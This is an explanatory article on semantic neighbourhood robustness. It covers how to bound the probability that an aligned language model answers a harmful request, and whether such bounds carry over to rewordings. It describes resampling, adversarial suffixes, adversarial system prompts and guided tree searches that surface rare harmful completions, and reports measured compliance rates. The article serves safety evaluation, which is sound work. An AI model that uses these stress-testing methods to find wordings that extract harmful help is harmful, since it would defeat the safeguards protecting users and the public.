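# Semantic neighbourhood robustness: whether a safety guarantee for one prompt extends to its paraphrases

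## What does it mean for a model to be safe on one prompt?

A language model has semantic neighbourhood robustness when its safety on one prompt carries over to other prompts that make the same request in different words. This matters because developers test models on finite lists of prompts, and users may phrase the same requests in ways those lists don't include. Whether safety carries over depends partly on what "safe" meant for the tested prompt.

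A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, take as their starting point:

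Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A prompt thus fixes a probability distribution over responses, and the reply that a user sees is one draw from it.

An aligned model is a language model that its developers have trained further, after its initial training on text, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This training makes harmful responses less likely but doesn't bring their probability to zero. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability, so every response remains possible unless the sampling procedure cuts off rare tokens. Suppose that a model opens its reply to some harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and with an agreement 2% of the time, and that 5% of the agreeing replies and 0.05% of the refusing replies then give real help. The total chance of a harmful response is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.0005, or about 0.0015.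 The second term covers responses like those Nazeri and colleagues found, which open with a warning about the law and then supply the information.

Someone who tried this prompt once would almost certainly see a refusal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single trial can miss. The study tested five aligned models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests, first taking one response to each request by greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token), then drawing 10,000 random responses to each.

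| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic classifier labelled the responses. With 10,000 tries per request, a classifier that mislabelled an average of one harmless response in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that errors were rarer than that, at least on that model's refusals, but some of the right-hand column may still be classifier error.

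*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by adding up the probabilities of likely continuations instead of sampling them. Four models gave no harmful greedy response to any of 100 harmful requests, so a test that recorded only greedy responses would score them equally. Yet the probability mass on harmful continuations ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

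### Harm judge, harm probability and ε-safety

To turn this into a definition, we first need a harm judge, which is any rule, classifier or person that labels a response harmful or harmless. Several papers call it an oracle. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained neural network or a human moderator, and their method needs only the judge's label.

The harm probability p(x) is the probability that a response sampled from the model for prompt x gets the label "harmful". Write h(y) = 1 when the judge labels y harmful and h(y) = 0 otherwise. Then

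p(x) = Σ Pr(y | x) · h(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Nobody can compute it directly, since the number of responses grows exponentially with their length, and the methods for estimating or bounding it are a subject of their own. A model is ε-safe on x when p(x) ≤ ε, where ε is a small tolerance that somebody has to choose.

The choice of ε matters when a model answers many queries. With ε = 0.0001, a model could produce about 100 harmful responses in a million independent queries and still be within its tolerance. With ε = 0.000001, the expected number is at most one. Angell and colleagues treat that case as producing at least one harmful output a day, which is correct on average, but some days may have none. If p(x) = ε, the chance of at least one harmful response in a million independent queries is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

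A single user can also get a rare harmful response by resubmitting the same prompt. If each response is harmful with probability p, this takes 1/p tries on average, or 10,000 tries at p = 0.0001. Borderline prompts take far fewer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled 20 responses from each of four aligned models to each of 876 harmful prompts. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant response, the median expected wait for compliance was two queries. Selecting these combinations guaranteed an observed compliance rate of at least 1 in 20, so the median describes prompts on which models fail relatively often and is little evidence about the rare failures that a small ε is meant to control.

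### What the harm probability depends on

p(x) also depends on the model, the judge, the sampling temperature, the permitted length and the system prompt, though the notation omits them.

In Larsen's data, the harm rate varies more than threefold depending on which model judges the responses and whether partial compliance counts as harmful. Two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of them, with a Cohen's κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.62, but their labels give different harm rates. If only full compliance counts as harmful, the rate is 5.6% by the first judge and 8.3% by the second. If partial compliance counts as well, the rates are 13.0% and 19.6%.

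A judge may also give the same response different labels on different runs. For each of 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five byte-identical responses, yet Larsen's Claude judge returned mixed labels for nine of those prompts. With such a judge, h(y) is random, and p(x) averages over the judge's randomness as well as the model's. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a method for proving bounds on the output distribution, rules this out by requiring a judge that always gives the same response the same label.

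Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its probability across tokens. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so low values concentrate the draws on the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), one response should get all the probability, so p(x) should be either 0 or 1. In practice, responses can still vary at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses in all five of Larsen's runs for only 73.4% of prompts. For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, Nazeri and colleagues proved that the harm probability is at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2 and at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1.0. These lower bounds come from a limited search, so the true values may be much higher and may not differ by the same factor.

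Higher temperatures are not always more dangerous. In Larsen's experiment, the share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision between runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0, but the overall rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen tentatively suggests that sampling at higher temperatures produces less coherent, and so less helpful, text. A bound on p(x) at one temperature does not transfer to another without further argument.

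The length limit matters because a response needs room to become harmful. Nazeri and colleagues stipulate that a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows, so raising the limit cannot lower p(x). The effect is less predictable with a judge that scores only the finished response, since a long apology at the end might change its verdict in either direction. Nazeri and colleagues limit responses to 128 tokens in their experiments, while Wadhwa and colleagues limit them to 16 or 32, depending on the task, which is rarely enough for detailed instructions.

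Finally, the system prompt is the text that an operator places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. The model conditions on both, so x is strictly the system prompt and the message together. Larsen used no system prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues combined each of their test requests with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts, drew 300 combinations per task and checked whether each had more than a 10% chance of producing an unacceptable response. On a toxicity task, Qwen3-4B provably exceeded that limit on 54 of the 300 combinations and provably stayed within it on 142, with the rest undecided. The requests varied too, so the spread is not due to the system prompts alone. Still, it shows why a safety figure for a request without a system prompt can't be assumed to hold for the same request in a product that adds one.

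From here on, we treat all of these settings as fixed when we write p(x). Two published harm rates for the same prompt are comparable only if their settings match, and they seldom do.

### Neighbouring definitions, and a warning about ε

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe when the probability P of an acceptable response is at least τ. Since p(x) = 1 − P, this is ε-safety with ε = 1 − τ. Their experiments use τ = 0.9, so ε = 0.1. This is a lenient standard, since a prompt that meets it could produce 100,000 harmful responses in a million queries.

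*Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) uses τ differently, as a limit on a harm score. A hypothetical ideal judge scores any piece of text between 0 and 1 according to how likely it is to cause harm. An output is locally τ-safe if the score stays below τ at every point while the output is being written, and a model is τ-safe if all its possible outputs are locally τ-safe. A smaller τ is therefore stricter, which is the reverse of how τ works for Wadhwa and colleagues.

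More importantly, local τ-safeness describes one output, while ε-safety measures how often bad outputs occur. A model that gives a flagrantly harmful answer once in 10,000 draws is 0.0001-safe on that prompt but is not τ-safe for any useful τ. Conversely, if every output scores 0.49, the model is τ-safe at τ = 0.5, though a stricter judge might label everything it writes as harmful. Full τ-safeness would extend to every rewording, because it covers every output regardless of the prompt. With a judge that labels an output harmful when its score reaches τ at any point, p(x) would be zero for all x. But no such ideal judge exists, so Fonseca and colleagues substitute a trained classifier that monitors the output and steers the model back when the score rises. In a test that forced Llama-3.1-8B to begin its answers compliantly, their method cut the share of unsafe responses from 55.4% to 25.0%,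 a real improvement but still far from zero.

The symbol ε needs similar care, as authors use it for at least three things besides the tolerance on harm.

- In work on adversarial examples it is commonly a distance, the largest change to an input that a guarantee covers.
- For Wadhwa and colleagues it is a search tolerance: their procedure may leave unexamined any partial or complete response whose own probability is at most ε.
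- Some certificates for defences against adversarial suffixes (text appended to a request to make the model more likely to comply) use ε in an assumption about attacks, namely that an attack still works with probability at most ε once enough of its characters have changed.

Confusing the search tolerance with the tolerance on harm would be a serious error, because many individually improbable responses can add up to a large probability. On the toxicity task, Wadhwa and colleagues set the search tolerance ε to 0.001, but for Qwen3-4B the average gap between the proved lower and upper bounds on P was still 0.224.

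### From one prompt to its rewordings

Take a mildly harmful request: "Write a fake doctor's note so that I can skip work tomorrow." Other people might put it like this:

- "I want tomorrow off. Make up a sick note that looks as if a doctor signed it."
- "Could you forge a medical certificate for my boss? I'm not ill, I just don't want to go in."
- "Draft a note from an invented physician excusing me from tomorrow's shift."

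Suppose someone has established that p(x) ≤ 0.0001 for the first wording, with the judge, temperature, length limit and system prompt all fixed. By the definition alone, this implies nothing about the other three wordings. Each has its own distribution over responses, so the third could have a harm probability of 0.5 without contradiction. If safety does carry over, it must be because of some further fact about the model, and there is reason not to take that fact for granted. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct responded harmfully to 9.3% of requests in their main wording and to 11.2% in paraphrase. These are averages, so the gap on particular requests could be much larger.

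The semantic neighbourhood of a prompt x, written N(x), is the set of prompts that count as making the same request as x. Deciding which prompts belong in N(x) is hard, but once the set is fixed, a model could be safe across it in two ways.

Worst-case robustness means the model is ε-safe on every prompt in N(x). A single wording with a harm probability above ε makes the claim false, however unlikely anyone is to type it.

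Distributional robustness means that the model is ε-safe on all but a stated share, say 1%, of prompts drawn from a stated distribution over N(x). On the remaining 1%, the harm probability can be as high as 1. This is tolerable if users phrase their requests as the distribution assumes, but much less so if someone is searching for those prompts.

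## How can the probability of harm on one prompt be bounded?

Both kinds of robustness start from a claim that p(x) ≤ ε for a single prompt, which requires an upper bound on p(x). The simplest way to get one is to sample responses and count the harmful ones.

### Sampling and the Clopper-Pearson interval

Suppose that someone draws n independent responses to x and the judge labels k of them harmful. The obvious estimate of p(x) is k/n, but this is zero whenever k is zero, however few responses the person drew. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, gives a range of values for p(x) instead. For a confidence level of 1 − α, its upper end is the value of p that solves

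Pr(k or fewer harmful responses in n draws | p) = α/2,

and its lower end is the value that solves

Pr(k or more harmful responses in n draws | p) = α/2.

If k = 0, the first equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = α/2, so the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). The lower end is zero. With n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/1,000), or about 0.0037. So after a thousand harmless responses in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model produces harm less than about once in 270 tries.

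The number of responses needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. To show that p(x) ≤ 0.0001 at the same confidence, a tester needs about 36,900 responses, none of them harmful. Showing that p(x) ≤ 0.000001 takes about 3.7 million. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per request, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to 82% of the requests. For each of those requests, taken alone, the upper bound on p(x) is about 0.00037.

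The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers each drew n responses and computed the interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain p(x). This coverage holds only if the tester fixes n in advance. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the interval doesn't narrow steadily as the sample grows, because each harmful response makes its ends jump upwards. A tester who keeps sampling until the upper end looks low enough no longer has 95% confidence.

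### The tree of possible responses

Someone who can read the model's next-token probabilities can add up probabilities instead of counting outcomes. Every possible response is a path through a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token and carries the probability the model assigns to that token at that point. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the text on it. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens, the tree has up to about 10⁶⁶² leaves, so any search covers only a tiny part of it.

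That part can still hold most of the probability. In an invented tree for the request for a fake doctor's note, with whole phrases in place of tokens, the model opens with "Sorry" (probability 0.90), "Sure" (0.07) or something else (0.03). The search has followed the first two openings one step further.

| Branch | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry", then "I can't help with that" | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | finished, harmless |
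| "Sorry", then "but here is" | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | unexplored |
| "Sure", then the fake note | 0.07 × 0.60 = 0.042 | finished, harmful |
| "Sure", then "but first" | 0.07 × 0.40 = 0.028 | unexplored |
| Any other opening | 0.030 | unexplored |

The harmful mass found so far is 0.042, so p(x) is at least 0.042. The branches exclude one another, so their probabilities add, and further search can't reduce the total. This lower bound is sound, meaning it holds however little of the tree the search has covered.

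An upper bound also has to count the unexplored mass, which is 0.103. The probabilities of all the responses below an unexplored branch add up to the probability of that branch. In the worst case all of these responses are harmful, so p(x) ≤ 0.042 + 0.103 = 0.145.

Now suppose the search explores "Sorry, but here is" and finds that 80% of its probability mass leads to a note. The harmful total rises by 0.036 and the harmless total by 0.009, so p(x) lies between 0.078 and 0.136. Exploring more of the tree narrows this range but never invalidates an earlier bound. The bounds are certain, given the model's probabilities and the judge's labels, so they need no confidence level.

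### Searching for harmful branches

The method of Nazeri and colleagues produces lower bounds of this kind on prompts where sampling finds no harmful responses. The main difficulty is reaching rare harmful branches in few steps, so the method uses the model's internal state as a guide. As a language model processes text, it passes a long vector of numbers from layer to layer. The researchers sample 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model and record the vectors that the tested model computes for them. They then subtract the average harmless vector from the average harmful one to get a direction v that tends to separate harmful from harmless text.

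The search then scores each partial response y by

score(y) = (b / length(y) + Σ cos(v, r(y))) × Pr(y | x),

where r(y) is the model's vector for y at a given layer and the sum runs over layers. A partial response scores well if its vectors point in the harmful direction and the model is reasonably likely to write it. The constant b favours short beginnings, so that the search doesn't abandon them merely because they look harmless at first.

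At each step, the search extends the highest-scoring partial response with each of its 10 or 20 most probable next tokens, and the judge checks each result. If a result is already harmful, the search adds its whole probability to the lower bound and stops extending it, because all its continuations also count as harmful. Half of the computing budget goes to this search, and the other half goes to extending the most promising leaves of the search tree with their most probable next tokens. If v guides the search poorly, the search finds less harm and the bound is weaker but still valid.

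The researchers ran seven experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. In one experiment, they asked Llama-3.2-3B, "What are the best ways to rob a bank?" At temperature 0.4, sampling found no harmful response and gave a 95% interval for p(x) from 0 to 0.100, which corresponds to about 35 responses. With the same number of tokens, the tree search gave a proven lower bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. At the other four temperatures, its lower bounds ranged from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 9 × 10⁻⁷.

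At temperature 0.4, the model is not 0.000001-safe on this question. We don't yet know whether it is 0.0001-safe, because the best lower and upper bounds on the probability of harm differ by a factor of about 75,000.

The search is much less useful when harm is common. In another experiment, the prompt asked Llama-3.1-8B for methods to rob a bank, one per line, and the judge was a list of words such as "gun" and "tunnel". At temperature 1.0, 8.6% of the sampled responses counted as harmful, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.207. The tree search, restricted to the 10 most probable tokens at each step, proved only that p(x) is at least 4 × 10⁻⁹. That is about six million times lower than the bottom of the sampling interval. (The two bank-robbery prompts went to different models, so the figures don't measure the effect of the wording.)

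If a lower bound on the probability of harm exceeds ε, the model is not ε-safe on the prompt. But no lower bound can show that the model is ε-safe, because the search may have missed harmful responses. Zero, for example, is a correct lower bound for every prompt, including one on which the model always complies. A lower bound of 10⁻⁹ rules out tolerances below 10⁻⁹, but the model could still be safe at a tolerance of 0.0001. Nazeri and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the harmful responses they found that the model cannot be certified for safety.

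### Bounding harm from both sides

BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, also tracks the unexplored mass, so it can certify some prompts as safe. It stores the explored part of the tree in a token trie, where responses with the same beginning share a path. The leaves of the trie make up the frontier. Some leaves are finished responses, which the judge has either accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved. The lower bound on p(x) is the rejected mass, and the upper bound is the rejected mass plus the unresolved mass.

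The algorithm starts with one unresolved leaf, the empty response, so the initial bounds are 0 and 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Select the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
2. If the leaf is a finished response, pass it to the judge. Acceptance lowers the upper bound by the leaf's probability, and rejection raises the lower bound by the same amount.
3. If the leaf is unfinished, run the model on it once. This is called a forward pass, and it gives the probability of every possible next token. Replace the leaf with its children, all of them unresolved. Neither bound moves, because the children's probabilities add up to the parent's.
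4. Stop when no unresolved leaf has a probability above the search tolerance, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list the files in a directory. The judge rejects any answer that contains a command for deleting files or changing permissions, or the name of the system's password file. After the first forward pass, the listing command `ls` has probability 0.60, the deletion command has 0.12, and several other openings have lower probabilities. BEAVER therefore expands `ls` first, and then its most likely continuation. It reaches two finished, harmless answers with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.18, which lower the upper bound on p(x) from 1 to 0.52. A third harmless answer lowers it to 0.42. Then a finished deletion command with probability 0.09 raises the lower bound to 0.09. The most likely remaining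 leaves each have a probability of 0.06, which is below the search tolerance of 0.08, so BEAVER stops after eight forward passes with p(x) between 0.09 and 0.42.

For some judges, a partial response is enough to determine the verdict. In the toy example, an answer that contains a deletion command is unacceptable however it continues, so a verifier that checks partial answers can reject both forbidden openings at once. This saves three forward passes and raises the lower bound to 0.17.

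The selection rule, which always expands the likeliest leaf, reaches a given search tolerance with the fewest expansions possible for a verifier of this type. Any such verifier has to expand every unfinished response whose probability exceeds the tolerance. Because a longer text is never more probable than its own beginning, the rule works through the tree in descending order of probability and expands only those responses. It isn't the fastest way to a verdict on every prompt, however. A rule that favours branches near known violations settled 178 of 300 coding prompts for Qwen3-4B, against 157 for the standard rule, though it used 30% more forward passes.

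### What BEAVER could certify

The experiments covered three tasks and five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 300 pairings of a request and an adversarial system prompt. In the privacy task, a response was unacceptable if it contained an email address from a leaked corporate archive. In the coding task, pattern-matching rules checked for insecure C or C++ code, and in the toxicity task a classifier scored the text. The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER proved risky (p(x) above 0.1), proved safe (p(x) at most 0.1) and left undecided.

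| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
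| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER certified 1,073 of the 4,500 combinations of model and prompt (24%) as safe. More than half of the certified combinations came from the privacy task, which limited responses to 16 tokens. In the coding task, which had a limit of 32 tokens, 46% of cases remained undecided.

Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a sampling verifier that draws complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as the sampling verifier did, with fewer than a quarter of the forward passes. It certified 281 rather than 52 for Gemma-3-12B, and 93 rather than 4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gain was smaller for prompts certified as safe, with 74 rather than 64 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On insecure code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many prompts to be risky.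 On privacy, the two verifiers gave almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

The 7.6 does not establish an advantage over sampling in general, for two reasons. First, BEAVER checks partial responses in the toxicity task, so it can reject a whole branch as soon as the text turns toxic. The sampling verifier can count only the probability of each full response it draws, which is usually tiny. Second, the sampling verifier has to reach certainty. A tester who accepts 95% confidence could draw 20 responses and find, say, that 10 are toxic. The Clopper-Pearson interval would run from 0.27 to 0.73, which is enough to call the prompt risky. With responses of at most 32 tokens, this would take at most 640 forward passes, while BEAVER used an average of 538.

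The certified bounds are also far looser than the tolerances that matter for heavily used models. To save memory, BEAVER discards unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. On the toxicity task, the discarded mass averaged 0.018 per prompt, so the average upper bound on p(x) couldn't fall below that, whatever the search found. A longer search tightens the bounds slowly. Lowering the search tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 for Qwen3-4B on the coding task raised the number of prompts certified safe from 24 to 93. But it also raised the average number of forward passes from 218 to 6,125, and the average gap between the two bounds was still 0.153.

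Refusals are hard to certify as safe because a model can word them in many ways, each with a small probability, and a certificate has to account for nearly all of them. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They sampled its reasoning on toxicity prompts and ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow each sample. Of the 301 cases where the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER certified the answer as safe in one and as risky in nine, and left 291 undecided.

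Certification is much easier when sampling excludes unlikely tokens. When Qwen3-4B sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from at most 20 likely tokens at each step, 189 of the 300 coding prompts were provably safe and only 9 remained undecided. A developer whose product has fixed sampling settings could certify those settings directly.

BEAVER's proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exact and repeatable. In practice they vary slightly from run to run, and two runs with identical settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts.

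Wadhwa and colleagues also built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search and ran it on 50 prompts per task with the same budgets. On toxicity, the search certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B and 6 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 47 and 8 for BEAVER. On insecure code, it certified 12 and 13 for the same two models, compared with 19 and 18 for BEAVER. The search certified no prompts as safe because it produces only lower bounds on the probability of harm. However, it was designed for prompts where harm is rare, and harm was common on many of these prompts.

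### Estimates without a proof

If a tester can do without a proof, much smaller probabilities come within reach. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harm is common, and then correct for the change. Write Q(y | x) for the probability that the unsafe version gives response y. The estimate from n responses is

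(1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) × Pr(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x),

so each harmful response counts less the more the unsafe version has inflated its probability. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 responses from the unsafe version are harmful and that the original model is 4,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 400 × (1/4,000) / 1,000 = 0.0001. A tester who sampled the original model 1,000 times would probably see no harm at all.

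To make the unsafe version, the researchers find a direction associated with refusal in the model's internal vectors and partly remove it as the model runs. Removing too much would produce responses that the original model would almost never write, which would make the estimates erratic. They therefore mix the unsafe version's token probabilities with the original's, or return to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings with an automated search on 10% of the requests.

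The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. The estimate is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be much too low. If the original model can give a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives, those answers carry very large weights. A sample of a few hundred responses may not contain any of them, and there would be no way to tell from the result that they were missing.

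The published checks can't rule this out for the rarest harms. The researchers left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful response, since they had nothing to compare the estimates with. For Olmo-3-7B, this excludes more than four-fifths of the requests. Some estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request, are far too low for ordinary sampling to confirm.

Kapoor and colleagues also search the tree, but much less deeply. They define harmful reachability as the total probability of harmful continuations within a set number of tokens, which is p(x) with a short length limit. To approximate it, they keep at most the two most likely tokens at each step for eight steps. A language model then judges each of the resulting continuations, of which there are at most 256. All discarded probability is labelled "unknown", so the harmful total is a sound lower bound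 on the probability of continuations that the judge would label harmful after eight tokens.

This figure isn't a lower bound on the harm in full responses, because eight tokens are enough to agree to a request but seldom enough to fulfil it, and a model that begins by agreeing may still refuse. The researchers also don't add the unknown probability mass to get an upper bound. If the two most likely tokens always covered 99% of the probability, at most 8% would be unknown after eight steps, but two tokens can cover less than that, so the 8% limit isn't guaranteed.

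The harmful total has some predictive value. Kapoor and colleagues computed it for 540 prompts per model, made by wrapping 30 harmful requests in 18 known jailbreak templates. They then sampled 100 full responses to each prompt and had a separate classifier judge them. The rank correlation between the harmful total and the classifier's judgements ranged from 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. That may be good enough to choose which prompts to test further, but it doesn't bound the probability of harm for any single prompt.

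All of these methods work on one fixed prompt, so a new wording needs a new calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to a distribution of prompts, but only by sampling prompts from it and running BEAVER on each one. When Angell and colleagues applied their estimator to rewordings of the same requests, some estimates changed by several orders of magnitude.

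## Which prompts count as neighbours of a given prompt?

Let x again be the request "Write a fake doctor's note so that I can skip work tomorrow". Nobody has a procedure that decides, for arbitrary text, whether it makes the same request as x and so belongs in N(x). Researchers therefore replace N(x) with sets whose membership a computer can check. A good substitute contains most of the prompts with the same intent as x and no others.

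If N(x) contains prompts with a different intent, some of them may be harmless, and a filter that blocks the whole neighbourhood will refuse them. Others may be harmful in a different way, and a model that fails on one of those will count as unsafe around x for an irrelevant reason. If N(x) leaves out most rewordings, which is usually the worse fault for safety, a guarantee over it can be true and still not cover what users type.

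### Counting edits

The simplest neighbourhoods count changes to the text. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ:

d(x, z) = number of positions i with xᵢ ≠ zᵢ.

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn x into z, so it also works when the lengths differ. Either distance gives a neighbourhood of radius r:

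N(x) = {z : d(x, z) ≤ r}.

The distance between two prompts can be counted in characters, tokens or words. If we count words, adding "Please" to the front of a prompt gives a Levenshtein distance of 1, while the Hamming distance is undefined because the new prompt is longer.

A small radius doesn't guarantee the same intent. Replacing "doctor's" with "wizard's" changes only one word, or six characters, but it turns x into a harmless joke, "Write a fake wizard's note so that I can skip work tomorrow". Changing a single word can also make a harmless request harmful. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how well vector representations separate safe from unsafe prompts, gives the example of replacing "fish" with "human" in a question about the best way to gut a fish.

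A small radius also misses many rewordings. "Could you forge a medical certificate for my boss? I'm not ill, I just don't want to go in" makes much the same request as x, but the two share only the words "a" and "I", and their Levenshtein distance is 17 words. A radius large enough to include this rewording also includes every prompt of up to 17 words, since we can turn x into any of them by replacing or deleting its twelve words and adding up to five more.

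Edit distance captures typing errors, dropped words and small insertions. It is also exact and quick to compute, which is why several of the proofs discussed later use it.

### Word lists and suffixes

A word-substitution set limits changes to replacements from a list. Each word w has a set S(w) that contains w itself and its permitted substitutes, and

N(x) = {z₁ z₂ … zₙ : zᵢ ∈ S(xᵢ) for every i}.

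Suppose the list has three options for "write" (write, draft, compose), four for "fake" (fake, bogus, phoney, forged), three for "note" (note, letter, certificate) and three for "skip" (skip, miss, dodge), and no substitutes for the other words. N(x) then has 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 members. The radius is the number of words that may change at once. Without a cap, it is the length of the prompt.

This approach goes back to Jia and colleagues, who in 2019 trained text classifiers with certified robustness to word substitutions. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues review that work and later methods in *NLP verification* (2025). They note that even a mild replacement, such as "best" for "good", can change whether one sentence follows from another. Whether a substitute fits also depends on context, since "letter" can replace "note" in x but not in a question about singing a high note. If the substitution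 list is carefully edited, most members of N(x) will keep the intent of x. But they will all keep its word order and sentence structure too, so N(x) excludes the request to forge a certificate and nearly every other free rewording.

Another option is to keep the request fixed and allow any suffix of up to d tokens:

N(x) = {x + s : length(s) ≤ d}.

This definition closely fits attacks that append an adversarial suffix to x, since each such attack produces a member of the set. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and d = 20, the set has about 3 × 10¹⁰³ members. Almost none of them are natural rewordings of x, because they all begin with its exact text. Some don't even preserve the original request, because a suffix such as "Actually, don't. Help me ask my boss for the day off instead" withdraws it.

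### Regions in a representation space

All of these definitions depend on the surface form. To get closer to meaning, researchers use a sentence encoder E, a model that turns a text into a vector of m numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A ball of radius r around x is then

N(x) = {z : ‖E(z) − E(x)‖ ≤ r},

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If we instead require each of the m coordinates to differ by at most r, the region is a cube. A box is more general and has its own limits aⱼ and bⱼ for each coordinate:

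N(x) = {z : aⱼ ≤ E(z)ⱼ ≤ bⱼ for j = 1, …, m}.

The following vectors are invented, and have two coordinates where real encoders have hundreds or thousands.

| Prompt | Vector | Distance from x |
|---|---|---|
| x, the fake doctor's note | (0.20, 0.70) | 0 |
| "I want tomorrow off. Make up a sick note that looks as if a doctor signed it." | (0.30, 0.55) | 0.18 |
| "Could you forge a medical certificate for my boss? …" | (0.45, 0.60) | 0.27 |
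| The fake wizard's note | (0.22, 0.68) | 0.03 |

A ball that includes both rewordings needs a radius of at least 0.27, so it also includes the wizard's note. The smallest box around x and its two rewordings runs from 0.20 to 0.45 in the first coordinate and from 0.55 to 0.70 in the second, and it also includes the note. A better encoder might put the note further away, but the definitions of a ball and a box don't ensure this.

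The ball comes from research on image classifiers, where it makes more sense. An image is already a list of numbers, so every nearby point is another image, and people usually can't see the difference, although Casadio and colleagues point out that a large enough ball includes images distorted beyond recognition. But no text lies halfway between "doctor" and "wizard", and most vectors close to E(x) are not the vector of any sentence. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, adds that methods from vision also transfer badly because language models generate text token by token, so a small change in the prompt that alters the first output token can alter everything after it.

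### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences. Strictly, the term means that E has no inverse, because some vectors don't correspond to any sentence. They also use it more loosely for any distortion that E introduces, such as giving nearby vectors to sentences with different meanings. Because of the gap, someone who has proved a property of a region can't list the sentences whose vectors lie in it.

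Their remedy is to build regions from sentences rather than from a fixed radius. For each original sentence they do the following:

1. Generate variants, either with rules (typing errors, repeated or missing words, changed word order) or with a language model that rewrites the sentence.
2. Compute the vectors of the original and its variants.
3. Rotate the coordinate axes to fit the directions in which the vectors vary most, so that the box will be tighter.
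4. Take the smallest box that contains all the vectors.

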